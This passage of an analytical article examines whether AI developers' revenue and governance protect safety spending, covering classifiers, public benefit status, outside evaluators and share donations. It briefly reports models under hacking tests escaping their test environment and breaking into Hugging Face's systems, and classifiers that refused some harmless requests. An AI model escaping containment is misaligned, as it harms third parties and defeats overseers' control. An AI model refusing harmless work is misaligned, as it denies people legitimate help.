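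Filters also use compute that could serve customers when chips are scarce. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. In an early evaluation, they cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they used a meaningful amount of compute and refused some harmless requests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether developers would rethink their guardrails as they face open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

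Alignment research on future models has the weakest commercial case because, even if it succeeds, the benefit may come years later and go partly to competitors and the public. OpenAI's superalignment team did this kind of work and didn't get enough chips.

Anthropic has given up revenue to keep limits on how its models may be used. It would not agree to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting that label in court, and warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. It took this position early in a year when its sales were growing far faster than planned, so the episode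 doesn't show what it would do in a year when sales fell short.

OpenAI is a counterexample from a year of heavy losses. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had presumably already paid for the chips, so it lost more time than cash. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

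### What protects safety spending?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the effect to ABC News using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high price, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other concerns. The status lets directors spend on safety at shareholders' expense but sets no minimum. Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

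Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to cut safety research after a bad quarter. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trust also doesn't set budgets, and could replace directors for neglecting safety only after it learned of the neglect.

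Neither arrangement changes what Anthropic owes. Its contracts oblige it to pay Amazon and Google but not to fund a safety team, so in a serious cash shortage it would pay those suppliers first.

Published safety frameworks can affect how companies behave, as OpenAI's did in August. Anthropic promises in its policy to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also warns that some future safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry adopts them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework, and may be most tempted to when a delay would lose it sales it badly needs.

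Outside evaluators make it harder for a developer to cut safety spending quietly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. It also plans for outside evaluators to track measures such as how it divides its compute, so they could report a fall in the share going to safety, though they couldn't reverse it.

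American regulation does little to protect safety spending so far. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that both safety advocates and opponents of regulation dislike it. Anthropic argues that transparency rules alone are not enough and that governments should be able to verify safety claims and impose civil penalties. Penalties would move more safety work into the group that protects revenue, because a developer that skipped it would risk a fine.

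### Does profit pay for safety or compete with it?

A profitable developer can pay for safety work without asking investors for money. Anthropic's operations have been bringing in cash, so it could double its safety compute with little effect on its finances. Mowshowitz notes that it had also not spent most of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI has no profits, so investors are in effect paying for monitoring that it doesn't charge customers for.

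A company that can afford safety research won't necessarily do more of it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with such a plan has an obvious use for each extra dollar in training better models. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The need for monitoring has presumably grown just as fast, and nobody outside the company knows whether the safety budget has kept up.

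The events of 2026 don't show that profit makes developers more or less cautious. OpenAI, which had by far the larger losses, paused training, while Anthropic, which was close to break-even, did not. But OpenAI's own models had just broken into another company. OpenAI's earlier refusals of chips for safety work came while it was growing fast. These cases suggest that incidents and competition for compute have affected safety work more than the size of losses has.

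Slowing down capabilities research need not hurt a developer's short-term finances. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples of how a developer might divide its compute. In the first, research to make models more capable takes 66%. In the second, the developer has agreed to slow down, so this research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. If customers are waiting for capacity, as they were at Anthropic in 2026, using more chips to serve them would raise revenue at almost no extra cost. The developer would lose out later if rivals kept training and released better models, which is why Amodei has called for developers to slow down together.

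### Donations that depend on the share price

Money for safety also comes from donations of the companies' shares, which are outside their budgets. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches some employees' donations, which led to the $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes such charges as a glimpse of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. In August, Anthropic told investors to expect a profitable quarter, according to *Financial Times* figures collected by Willison (2026). The donation charge was enough to turn the expected profit into a loss.

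The charge was about five times the quarter's estimated safety compute, but nobody has published how much of the matched money goes to AI safety. Employees choose the causes, and many may prefer global health or local charities. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, an unofficial wiki, guesses that Anthropic shareholders sympathetic to effective altruism might eventually give $25 billion to $70 billion. That guess assumes a company value of $350 billion, far below the present one, and depends on people keeping their pledges. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, and its supporters fund several causes besides AI safety.

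In October Anthropic proposed a public benefit fund that would start with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). With earlier pledges, about 20% of the company would go to public benefit. Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, so the fund's contribution to safety work can't be estimated.

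The fund's value would swing more than the share price. If Anthropic starts at $1 trillion, the fund's 5% is worth $50 billion. If the company's value rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added another 2% of the company, the fund's shares would be worth $105 billion. If the value fell to $500 billion and the board added nothing, they would be worth $25 billion. A fund that sold shares early and kept the cash would avoid some of this risk.

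OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has the same exposure. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that the foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion and would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how the money would be split between the two, and resilience is broader than alignment research.

When a developer's revenue and loss both turn out worse than forecast, its share price will probably fall. Outside safety researchers could then lose donations while the company is looking for costs to cut. In a boom, donors have more to give, but safety teams inside the companies may be short of chips. Donations can help with that only if outside researchers can buy compute and get access to the models they want to study.
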